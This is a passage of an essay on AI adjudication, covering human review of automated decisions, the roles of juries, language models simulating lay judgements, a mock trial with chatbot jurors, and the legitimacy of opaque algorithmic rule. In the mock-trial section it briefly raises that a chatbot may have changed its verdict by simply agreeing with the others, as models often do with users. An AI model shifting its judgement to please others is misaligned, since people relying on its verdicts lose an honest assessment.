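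Huq's best argument concerns Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he took from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The government refused Taylor housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to strongly support human review, but Huq answered that the people the machine rightly refused, whom he called the Elizabeth Taylors, will ask for review too.

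An invented example shows how human review can fail to reduce mistakes. Suppose the machine refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 appeal, including 40 of the 50. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time corrects 32 of the wrongful refusals but wrongly approves 32 of the other 160 people who appealed, so the total stays at 50 mistakes. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, the total rises to 60. Huq had evidence that human review can have this effect. In two studies of probation officers who could override a risk tool, the overrides made its predictions less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the gaps between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

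But adding up mistakes this way treats them all alike. The better reviewer reduces the number of people wrongly refused a home from 50 to 18, and a government might reasonably accept 32 undeserved approvals in return. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Huq is right that undeserved approvals also do harm, since the home could have gone to someone in need, so the right balance will differ between kinds of case. The probation and bail studies concern predictions, so they are weak evidence about who should decide what a dying burglar deserves.

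Huq observed that American defendants mostly speak through lawyers and that courts restrict those who represent themselves. He inferred that the law doesn't value personal participation for its own sake. But Fuller and Waldron care more about whether anyone listens than about who speaks. In a footnote, Huq conceded that he might have no complete answer to the claim that a state's moral authority depends on citizens taking part in its legal decisions, though he didn't find the claim compelling.

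He also argued that machine decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose what to predict and from which data. That is a fair description of a risk score, but it is much less true of a language model, whose designers never worked out what should count in an eviction case.

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq used the term more broadly, to mean that a tool must not rely on flawed data, must perform to industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Under this right, Catherine Taylor could not demand that a person read her file, but she could complain that the background check was badly built, and fixing it would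 help everyone.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would go further and give her an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with much of Huq's diagnosis and concludes that the European right has failed to secure either accurate decisions or dignity. He would involve people before and after an automated decision, and in supervising the whole system, rather than require a human in every case. Before a court starts using an eviction system, for instance, tenants might help decide what it may consider.

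Huq still thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine", and he found such an element in many civil and criminal trials. He gave the technical reason that the tools of 2020 were good at prediction and little else. A language model will answer an ethical question, well or badly, so this reason is weaker than it was. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) offers a more lasting objection, that the flaws of human judges don't show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

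### What happens to the law itself

An AI arbiter might treat every individual fairly and still change the law for the worse. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures to the facts. Because AI makes codified justice easier to provide, they expect courts to use more of it and people to value consistency more. Discretion would then start to look like a defect, which would make AI more attractive.

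Their example is murder, which some American laws define partly by whether the killer had a "malignant heart", a moral judgment. If programs handled most other questions well, this one would begin to look like an expensive nuisance, and lawmakers could redefine the crime in terms that a program can measure. This might lead a judge who has seen the burglary rule produce thousands of correct 40-month sentences to regard the dying man's plea as a request for special treatment.

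Re and Solow-Niederman accept that some of this could be an improvement, since discretion can also conceal prejudice. They suggest dividing the work between humans and machines, but their main proposal is that government do more to shape the market for AI justice, so that vendors have a reason to build something other than the fastest and cheapest product. Their forecast is hard to test, but courts can move in this direction without AI, as they did under the federal sentencing guidelines, which relied on little more than a table.

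van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, is concerned with how people learn to see what matters in a case. She draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that much of morality consists of looking at someone again and seeing them more justly. Murdoch's own example was a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar, makes herself look again, and finds her refreshingly simple. Van Grunsven argues that law can help a society to see better in this way, and that AI adjudication disrupts it.

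In the English case R v R (1991), the courts upheld a man's conviction for attempting to rape his wife and abandoned a rule, in print since 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of this. Human judges had taken about 250 years to see what was wrong with the rule, so having a human judge does not guarantee a just ruling. But a program trained on their rulings would have had 250 years of examples against the wife. Volokh's repeated contests would help only if the evaluators had already learned to see her as a victim, and people learn that partly from the courts.

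## What a jury of peers does

A right to a human judge would not include a right to a jury. A single salaried judge can listen to a defendant, show mercy and answer for the sentence. A jury adds people who don't work for the state, usually know little law, and serve only temporarily. In serious criminal trials in England and Wales, and in most American ones, twelve jurors decide whether the defendant is guilty, while the judge explains the law and usually chooses the sentence.

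### The jury's four jobs

When two witnesses disagree about who threw the first punch, the jurors decide whom to believe. Twelve people notice and remember more than one person does, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than any of its members. But jurors make mistakes that a judge would probably avoid. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* cites a study by the psychologist and lawyer Shari Seidman Diamond, who found that jurors had misunderstood their instructions in 17% of cases. If a machine found facts more accurately than jurors, courts would not need juries just to find facts.

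Jurors also apply standards that the law leaves open, such as what is "reasonable" or "dishonest". In the English case Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire, and it did. He said he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence. A jury that applies this standard partly reports how careful people usually are, which a survey could check, but it also decides how careful they ought to be, and a survey couldn't settle that.

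A jury is also meant to protect the defendant from the state. In Duncan v. Louisiana (1968), the US Supreme Court described the jury as a safeguard against overzealous prosecutors and "the compliant, biased, or eccentric judge". A government can promote judges who please it, but it has little leverage over jurors, who have no career in the courts. An AI arbiter has no career either, but the government would choose it, pay for it and decide when to replace it.

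Finally, jurors share responsibility for the punishment. The legal historian James Whitman has argued that the rule of proof beyond reasonable doubt began as a comfort to Christian jurors, who feared damnation if they convicted an innocent man. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has required unanimity to convict for serious crimes in every American state, so each juror who votes to convict could have prevented the conviction. Twelve programs could vote too, but none of them would be troubled by the result. It is hard to say how much jurors' sense of responsibility protects defendants, since each juror can also shift the blame to the other eleven.

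### Who counts as a peer

In Magna Carta (1215), King John promised not to imprison a free man except by the lawful judgment of his peers or by the law of the land. A peer was a social equal, so barons would judge barons. The English nobility kept this privilege until 1948, with the House of Lords trying its own members for serious crimes. Everyone else was tried by jurors who had enough property to qualify, a requirement that Parliament abolished only in the 1970s. In 1956 the judge Patrick Devlin described the English jury as "predominantly male, middle-aged, middle-minded and middle-class".

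The US Constitution promises an "impartial jury" and doesn't mention peers. In 1880 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that let only white men serve, and since 1975 it has required courts to draw jurors from a fair cross-section of the community. This rule applies to the jury pool, not the twelve jurors chosen from it, so a black defendant can still face an all-white jury. Many states also bar anyone with a felony conviction, which excludes people who know firsthand what it is like to stand trial.

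Shamena Anwar and colleagues (2012) studied felony trials in Florida and found that when the jury pool was all white, juries convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one black person. Real juries can therefore fall far short of being a defendant's peers, and this harms defendants. But the result is also a reason to care who sits on a jury, and a court can improve its juries by widening the pool. A single AI arbiter would judge every defendant with the same outlook.

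### Juries that acquit against the law

Jury nullification occurs when a jury acquits a defendant even though the law and the evidence support a conviction. English jurors have been free to do this since 1670, when a court ruled that judges could not punish them for their verdict. An acquittal is also normally final, so the prosecution can't ask another jury to correct it.

Many people admire the jury that acquitted Clive Ponting in 1985. Ponting, a senior official at the British Ministry of Defence, had sent a Member of Parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in the Falklands War because he believed ministers were misleading Parliament. He admitted sending them and argued that he had acted in the interest of the state. The jurors acquitted him even though the judge had told them that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of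 the day, which left Ponting almost no defence.

Hardly anyone now defends the jury in the Emmett Till case. In 1955 two white men, Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam, abducted and murdered Till, a black 14-year-old, in Mississippi. An all-white jury acquitted them after about an hour. A few months later they described the killing in a paid magazine interview, knowing that the state could not try them again. The defence had suggested that the body might not be Till's, so the jurors could claim they had a doubt. The jury very probably nullified the law, but nobody can prove it because juries give no reasons.

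Eisha Jain, a law professor at the University of North Carolina (UNC), doubts that an AI juror could do the same. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports her view that it would not see nullification as an option, or ask why a case was in criminal court at all. She may be right about a program instructed to apply the law. But nullification is simply a verdict of not guilty, and a court could tell a language model to acquit whenever it found a conviction would be unjust.

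There are good reasons not to give an AI arbiter a jury's power to refuse to convict. The Ponting jury acquitted one man and left the Official Secrets Act in force, but a program that tried every secrets case and refused to convict would in effect have repealed the Act. The government could also change the program after an acquittal it disliked, whereas after Ponting's acquittal, ministers who wanted a tougher law had to get it through Parliament, which took until 1989.

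A program that strictly applied the law would probably have convicted Ponting, Bryant and Milam. A court that used such a program could let a human jury set aside its convictions. That would protect defendants like Ponting, but a jury like the one in Mississippi could also set aside a just conviction.

### Judgement by someone who could be in the dock

Another argument for juries doesn't depend on how well they decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever passes judgement in a democracy should be open to the same judgement in turn, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving knows that another jury could convict her next year. In their view, this gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, since citizens judge one another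 under laws that bind them all. An AI arbiter can't go to prison, so it fails the condition however accurate it is. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for AI jurors when it also tries AIs as defendants.

This argument is separate from worries about accuracy. Suppose Parliament gave every juror lifelong immunity from prosecution for the kind of crime they had tried. Conscientious jurors might still return the same verdicts, but a defendant could object that they were applying to him a law they no longer had to obey. If that objection is good, it also applies to an AI arbiter.

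Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury as the clearest example of role-reversibility, though they accept that this was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for juries. Jurors fit the condition best because they hold power over a defendant for one trial and then become ordinary citizens again, whereas a judge holds that power for years over people who will almost never hold it over her.

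But judges rarely stand in the defendant's place either. A senior judge is very unlikely to face trial for shoplifting or benefit fraud. If the condition requires only that she could legally be tried, she meets it, but it demands very little and gives her no particular reason to imagine herself in the dock. If it requires a realistic chance of being tried, most judges fail it, and so do some jurors. American courts exclude non-citizens from juries, so no juror at a migrant's trial for re-entering the country illegally could commit that crime.

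The best reply is that a judge must still obey the law, even if she is unlikely to break it, while a machine can't be prosecuted. This is a reason to prefer either a judge or a jury to an AI arbiter, but it gives juries only a modest advantage over judges.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts role-reversibility as a condition for human judges but doubts that it applies to AI judges. He argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to stop judges from treating their own group more leniently than others. A program has no group of its own to favour, but the officials who write its instructions do.

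Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answer that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. People plausibly show more mercy when they can imagine being on trial themselves, but the jurors in Mississippi could probably imagine that very easily, and they sympathized with the killers. Role-reversibility makes a juror answerable to the same law as the defendant, but she can still be unfair to the victim.

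### Simulating ordinary people

Judges often have to guess what ordinary people would think. In Leonard v. PepsiCo (1999), a television advertisement jokingly offered a $23 million fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points, and a viewer tried to claim it. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed his case without a jury, ruling that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and she had no way to check how they had understood it. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments with language models in place of people to test whether the models could help judges.

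Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, collected about 10,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answer came from a session with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to look consistent. In many sessions he told the model to play a particular person, such as a married 61-year-old homeowner who leans Democrat. In two of the experiments he changed one detail of a story between sessions and measured whether the models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's had.

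The law professor Christopher Jaeger ran the negligence experiment. Participants read about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution, and Jaeger varied how common the precaution was and how much it cost. Participants cared much more about whether other people took the precaution than about its cost, which is what textbooks emphasise.

Another law professor, Roseanna Sommers, ran the consent experiment. In her story, a customer buys an item only for the reward points and plans to give it to charity. A shop assistant lies either about the points or about what the item is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they saw more consent in that version.

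| Change in the story | Rating | Change among people | Change among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | Negligence, 21-point scale | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap, instead of costly | Negligence, 21-point scale | +1.11 (could be chance) | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the item | How much it mattered, 1 to 7 | +0.85 | +1.40 |
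| The lie is about the points, instead of the item | Consent, 1 to 7 | +1.04 | +0.35 |

In every row, the average rating moved in the same direction for models as for people. Seven of the eight models reproduced each of the two consent results, and six of the seven in the negligence experiment gave more weight to custom than to cost, so the models were not just repeating the textbooks.

The third experiment concerned a $2.99 fee that a company had hidden in fine print after promising no fees. Like the people in the original study, all eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent, and lowest on fairness. Five of the eight were closer to the lay participants than to a group with legal training, but that split could easily arise by chance.

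The models were much less reliable about how strongly people felt. When the lie was about the points, people rated consent at 4.72 out of 7 on average, which is above the midpoint, while the models gave 2.42, well below it. Both ratings were higher than in the other version, but a juror has to decide whether the customer consented, and the average person and the average model would disagree on that.

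The models may also have learned the results of these experiments from Jaeger's and Sommers's articles, which appeared several years before the models did. Fresh sessions don't solve this problem, and Arbel accepts that he can't rule it out. A stronger test would use an unpublished experiment.

Arbel also warns that models' answers skew towards common opinions and may misrepresent minorities. A simulated jury could therefore resemble the all-white pools in Florida, even with many personas. He recommends models as a cheap check on a judge's intuition and as a substitute for mock juries, which can cost a litigant $50,000 or more. He does not recommend them as arbiters, though he calls role-reversibility "quaint" in a footnote.

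### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Even a model that predicted jury verdicts accurately could not simply replace juries. Suppose 100 defendants have cases that are alike in the data the model uses, and it gives each a 70% chance of conviction. If its estimates are good, real juries would acquit about 30 of them. A program that always returned the more likely verdict would convict all 100. It could match the juries' total by acquitting 30 at random, but no defendant's verdict should be decided by chance. Real jurors may acquit those 30 because of information missing from the model's data, such as a witness's account not holding up under questioning.

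Programs that predict jurors' judgements also need real juries to learn from. If programs replaced jurors in 2030, nobody would find out what jurors in 2040 would have thought reasonable, and the programs would go on applying the standards of 2030. Arbel suggests retraining models as attitudes change, but that takes fresh human judgements. Surveys could supply some, but people might think less carefully when answering a survey than when deciding whether to send a real person to prison.

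The basic difference is authority. Even if a pollster predicted every election correctly, the country would still have to vote, because only voters have the right to choose a government. Likewise, a defendant can object that the twelve people with the right to acquit him never considered his case, even if they would have convicted him.

This objection is weaker when a court has to answer only a factual question about what people think. To decide whether a juice label misleads shoppers, the court mostly needs a good prediction of shoppers' answers. Negligence is harder, as Arbel recognises, because the jury must also decide how careful people should be.

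### Three chatbots try a teenager

On 24 October 2025, the UNC law school held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, adapted it from a juvenile case in which he had defended the accused. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old black student at a mostly white school. A white student testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare while another black student demanded money. Justus testified that he had never moved towards the boy and knew nothing about a robbery.

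Law students played the lawyers and the witnesses, and software passed their words to the chatbots as text. The chatbots then argued for several rounds. ChatGPT at first favoured conviction, Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok described itself as torn. All three reached a verdict of not guilty, on the grounds that Justus's presence did not prove that he shared the other student's intent. In the real case, a judge quickly convicted the defendant, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

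The UNC School of Law contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", which overstates the evidence. One judge convicted Justus, and appeal courts rarely decide the facts afresh. No human jury heard either version, so the trial can't show whether chatbots differ from jurors. The evidence also differed, because the chatbots could only read about the size and stare that made the victim afraid. The acquittal may well have been right on the law, but a human jury that watched the same students might also have acquitted.

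ChatGPT's change of position is also hard to interpret. It may have responded to a better argument or just agreed with the others, as models often do with their users. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher at UNC, noticed that the chatbots reported confidence scores of around 0.55 while claiming to be undecided. If that number meant a 55% chance of guilt, he said, the verdict should have been not guilty, because 55% is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

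Jain missed the way real jurors talk, and wanted them to recall how they had made judgements at 15. Someone who once stood by while a friend did something stupid knows that a boy can be present without joining in. The chatbots reached the same conclusion from the legal definition, which was enough in this case but might not be when the definition supports the opposite conclusion.

Kennedy opposes AI jurors because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also points out that most American defendants never get a jury, because they plead guilty in a bargain with the prosecutor. Without AI trials, these defendants may get no trial.

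### The queue for jury trial in England and Wales

Court delays also put pressure on juries, with or without AI. LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials* reports that the Crown Court, where juries sit in England and Wales, had 80,829 unfinished cases at the end of June 2026, almost twice as many as in 2020. Nearly a third had waited a year or more, according to Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026). In November 2025 David Lammy, then justice secretary, proposed keeping juries only for the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and for other crimes likely to bring more than three years in prison. A single judge would have tried the rest of the Crown Court's cases.

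The government has since dropped most of that plan. Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, announced the change on 4 October 2026, in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The House of Commons passed the amended Courts and Tribunals Bill on 13 October, and it still needs approval from the House of Lords. The Commons Justice Committee had criticised ministers for not giving more concrete evidence that trials without juries would save time.

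The bill would still let judges sit alone in some long and technical fraud cases. It would also end defendants' right to choose a jury for mid-level offences, and raise the longest sentence magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18, with a possible later rise to 24. Magistrates are mostly volunteers who sit in twos and threes without a jury. In *Jury trials are still under threat*, the reform advocate Fiona Rutherford cites a government estimate that these changes would move 5,500 jury trials to the magistrates' courts, which have their own record backlog of 380,000 cases.

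Rutherford adds that magistrates get ten days' training before they start and are largely older and white, with over 90% from white-collar careers. Magistrates could in principle stand trial themselves, so they satisfy role-reversibility about as well as a judge does, but many defendants would not call them peers. According to Barrister Magazine's *‘Justice prevails’*, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, says women, older people, and black and mixed-race people choose jury trial more often than others, so these groups would lose most from the change.

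If delay can justify moving a trial from a jury to magistrates, it could one day justify moving it to a machine that decides in minutes. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, left the future of juries to politicians, but argued that people should have a fundamental right to have other humans decide the final outcome, unless they agreed otherwise in advance. That right would protect an unwilling defendant from an AI arbiter but would not guarantee a jury, since a single human judge would satisfy it.

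## The view that opaque algorithmic rule is illegitimate even when it decides well

Anyone who lives under a court's decisions can object to opaque rule, whereas only a defendant can claim a human judge or a jury. The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher made the best-known form of this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what people in the system can do. An algocracy doesn't require machines to seize power, and humans may still hold every official post.

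### Danaher's argument

Danaher separated opacity from the more familiar complaint that governments and companies collect personal data in secret. A woman could agree to every use of her data and still have no idea why a program picked her for a tax audit. In slightly simplified form, his argument is:

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
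2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, increasing reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He based the first premise on moral equality. A state that forces people to do things should treat them as capable of judging its reasons. People must be able to examine and criticise the factors that the tax office's program relies on, though they needn't know every detail. It isn't enough for the office to say that the program finds likely evaders.

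To illustrate the second premise, Danaher described Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is space, so very different products share a shelf. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher feared that public decisions would also come to depend on systems people can't follow, even though the early ones would be fairly easy to follow. He blamed secrecy, machine learning, and the way engineers build new programs on top of old ones until no one can follow the whole.

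He was writing about programs that search data for patterns, and language models complicate his second premise. An AI arbiter that reads a tenant's letter and answers in plain English lets her take part in her own case. It also seems to let her understand the ruling, but only if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the result. However, a legal system of human judges and jurors gives many thousands of people a role in applying the law. If a single program replaced them, only the people who train and instruct it would have that role.

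Danaher's conclusion is also weaker than the claim that opaque rule is illegitimate even when it decides well. He didn't assert the further premise this claim needs, that better outcomes do not make up for the loss of participation and understanding. He thought legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. A respectful process can also lead to terrible decisions, which someone who cared only about procedure might accept. On Danaher's view, a large enough gain in accuracy could justify some opacity.

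### Resisting algocracy or living with it

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov wanted citizens to sabotage such systems. Danaher doubted they could, because the technology is everywhere and people barely notice it, and he thought too much would be lost if they succeeded. An understaffed tax office that gave up its software would catch fewer evaders, leaving less money for public services. He also took seriously the law professor Tal Zarsky's argument that a program might avoid the unconscious biases of human officials. Zarsky suspected that some members of the majority prefer human officials because they expect those officials to favour them. Danaher didn't fully accept Zarsky's argument about bias, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but it gave him another reason not to dismantle these systems wholesale.

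Danaher then looked for ways to keep the systems and preserve participation. Human review is the obvious one, but a reviewer can't properly check a decision she can't follow. If the law allowed only systems that experts can follow, ordinary citizens would depend on the experts. He counted this "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, as a threat too.

He had also proposed, in 2013, improving people's reasoning with drugs or implants. He now thought this would at most raise ordinary people to the level of experts, because even the cleverest human can't follow a process that sorts billions of data points. He found it even less promising for citizens to record officials as officials record them, since a recording doesn't show how a program reached its decision.

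Danaher also considered giving everyone a private AI assistant, which is now fairly easy. A tenant can paste a ruling into a chatbot and ask why she lost. But his objections still apply, because somebody else designs the assistant, companies and governments hold most of the data, and users may defer to it. His example was chess, where teams of humans and computers were then playing the best games. Top players could be poor partners because they overruled the computer too often. The tenant's chatbot can also only guess why a different program ruled against her, but the guess may still help her appeal, since she mainly needs to find a weak point in the ruling.

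His best hope was a law restricting governments to reviewable systems, combined with enhancements that would let everyone review them. He thought the law would be fairly easy to pass but doubted that the enhancements would arrive in time, so his conclusion was pessimistic.

### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund (2007) supports the missing premise in *Democratic Authority*. He calls the inference that whoever knows best what to do should therefore be in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, a program that decided cases better than every judge in the country would still need some other basis for the right to decide them.

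The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund didn't think that. He argued in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that expertise can justify authority, but only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He limited the test to reasonable people so that a Nazi could not veto every government. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund argued, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

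Suppose a developer shows that its AI arbiter agrees with a panel of retired judges in 95% of eviction cases. A tenant who thinks retired judges favour landlords can reasonably deny that this proves the arbiter's expertise. She would have much less reason to reject a test of whether it can tell if a payment reached a bank account. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger where people disagree about what a good decision is than in routine disputes about checkable facts.

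Estlund also thought that accuracy matters. A coin toss is fair to both sides, but nobody would feel bound by its verdict. A properly conducted jury trial binds people, within limits, even when the jury is wrong, so a jailer who privately believes a prisoner is innocent may not release him. Estlund argued that trials have this authority because they tend to find the truth and follow a procedure that reasonable people can accept. By this standard, an AI arbiter would have to be both reasonably accurate and generally acceptable, and Volokh's contest tests only accuracy.

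### Explanations owed to the public

A parliament could answer Estlund's question by passing a law that appoints an AI arbiter. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gives a reason this might still fail if the system is opaque in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He asks of any power what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Good verdicts answer only the first question. Citizens also need to be able to find out whether the people in power are following the rules and have a right to their power. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

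Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. He really is a constable, but neither of you can prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority over you. Lazar compares voting for a hidden power to agreeing to something without knowing what it is. A parliament that appointed an AI arbiter without being able to find out how it decides would be in much the same position.

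Most writers say that officials owe an explanation to the person a decision affects. Lazar thinks they owe it mainly to the whole political community. If a secret program convicts a guilty man, he may have little to complain about, but his fellow citizens can object that someone is exercising power in their name and they can't check it. On this view, a court need not explain every ruling to everyone, as long as it can explain the system, and particular rulings when asked. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar would have a system's operators show that its training data are suitable evidence, that it is robust, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. The last is by far the hardest to show for a language model.

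Lazar requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to tell that power is being used properly, but she doesn't have to understand everything about how it works. His standard therefore allows for a sceptic's point that few citizens understand how their government sets interest rates or tests medicines, and that this doesn't make either illegitimate. The citizen might judge whether power is being used properly by reading what independent auditors found. Danaher would say that she then depends on experts, but she can still compare auditors who disagree, which is impossible when a system's owner won't let anyone inspect it. Some AI systems could therefore meet Lazar's standard if their owners gave up much of their secrecy.

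### Matching the law and following it

Tasioulas thinks that the rule of law also concerns how a judge arrives at a ruling, so even published rules and excellent results would not satisfy him. The rule of law partly requires officials to apply the rules they have announced, so that people can plan their lives around them. Volokh would be content if an AI judge's rulings matched those rules, but Tasioulas wants the judge to reach its rulings because of the rules.

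He illustrates the difference with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. The researchers had chosen the training pictures to produce this mistake. He also mentions Lex Machina, which apparently predicts who will win a patent case better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If it also decided cases, its rulings might match a judge's very often, but a company that lost because of its choice of law firm would not have lost on the basis of patent law.

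This matters in practice because a program that relies on snow will fail when somebody photographs a husky in winter, and one that relies on law firms will fail when a bad firm brings a good case. Tasioulas adds a moral reason, which he calls reciprocity. When a landlord and a judge are both guided by the same statute, each treats the other as someone who can understand and follow a rule. He thinks this relationship has value even when the judge gets the law wrong. He accepts that it might sometimes be worth giving up for consistency and speed, and he does not argue against AI judges overall.

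### One model in every court

Scale makes all these objections more serious. In a study that Tasioulas takes from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, one American asylum judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, though cases were assigned at random. Using a single model for every case could remove this disparity, but a model as strict as the first judge would treat every applicant the way only the unluckiest are treated now.

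The average error rate can hide this risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2,000 eviction cases a year depend on whether rent is late if the bank was closed on the due date. If one judge in ten misreads the rule, about 200 tenants wrongly lose their homes. Their lawyers can cite contrary rulings by other judges, and an appeal court will probably settle the matter. Now suppose one model decides every case, and there is a 10% chance it has learned the wrong reading. The expected number of victims is still 200, but the actual number will be either none or 2,000. If it is 2,000, there are no contrary rulings to alert anyone, and an appeal to the same model will probably fail.

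With a single model, engineers may be able to correct a mistake in every court overnight once somebody finds it, whereas correcting a hundred judges can take years of appeals. But anyone who can do this can also change the law just as quickly. Suppose a statute requires landlords to make repairs within a "reasonable time", and an update changes the arbiter's interpretation of this from 14 days to 28. Tenants across the country could then wait two weeks longer for repairs, though no parliament voted on the change and no court heard argument about it. When a supreme court makes such a change, it publishes a judgment that people can criticise and a legislature can reverse.

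The change can be unintended. Engineers might retrain a model to write shorter answers or resist hacking and also make it harsher on late repairs, perhaps without noticing. Lazar describes a deliberate change, using the example of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The chief executive of its developer could tell engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which would affect decisions about defendants in dozens of jurisdictions. Lazar argues that nobody could previously have done this except through a legislature or the courts.

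Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, calls the wider danger "algorithmic rule by law". In I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, she warns that a state can enforce its rules by algorithm, efficiently and while appearing to act legally, yet weaken the protection law is supposed to give people against the state.

Courts could reduce the danger of updates by fixing the version of the model and requiring permission to change it. Before each update, officials would run several thousand old cases through both versions and publish every ruling that changed. Parliament could then see a change from 14 days to 28 and reject it before it took effect. Mistakes would take longer to correct, and the test would miss changes that affect only cases unlike the old ones. The vendor would also have to let a public body control its product.

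### Human officials are opaque too

Defenders of algorithms have a strong reply, which is that human judges are opaque too. A judge may not realize that she disbelieves a witness because of his accent, and if she does realize it, she can leave it out of her written judgment. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators can examine its data and the goal its designers gave it, and can change an input to see whether the output changes. They added that this works only if the law makes designers keep the necessary records and open them to inspection.

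Volokh's test with a witness's race is one use of this method. With a language model, testers also have to allow for random variation. Suppose they run 10,000 eviction files twice unchanged, and 150 rulings switch in the tenant's favour while another 150 switch against. They then run the files again with a foreign surname for the tenant, and 150 switch in the tenant's favour and 400 against. About 250 more tenants, or one in 40, lose because of the surname, which is a more precise figure than any investigator could get for a human judge.

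This is a good answer to anyone who prefers human judges because they are supposedly more transparent about bias. Tasioulas offers two responses, but neither defeats it. First, he says a shared human nature helps people interpret one another. That is true, but it also helps them invent flattering explanations. Second, he says human judging at least offers the possibility of real explanation and answerability, which gives people something to hope for, but that hope may not do much for a tenant facing a prejudiced judge.

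But detecting bias doesn't settle who should decide. Suppose the tests show that the arbiter rules against tenants slightly more often than the old judges did. Someone has to decide whether this is a bias or a correction of the judges' leniency, and they can't work that out by altering more files. Someone also has to choose which details to alter and how to respond to the results. If the vendor makes these choices, it governs the courts, however carefully it tests. A program that passed every test would still be like the self-appointed magistrate whom everyone obeys, unless the people it judges had some part in appointing it.

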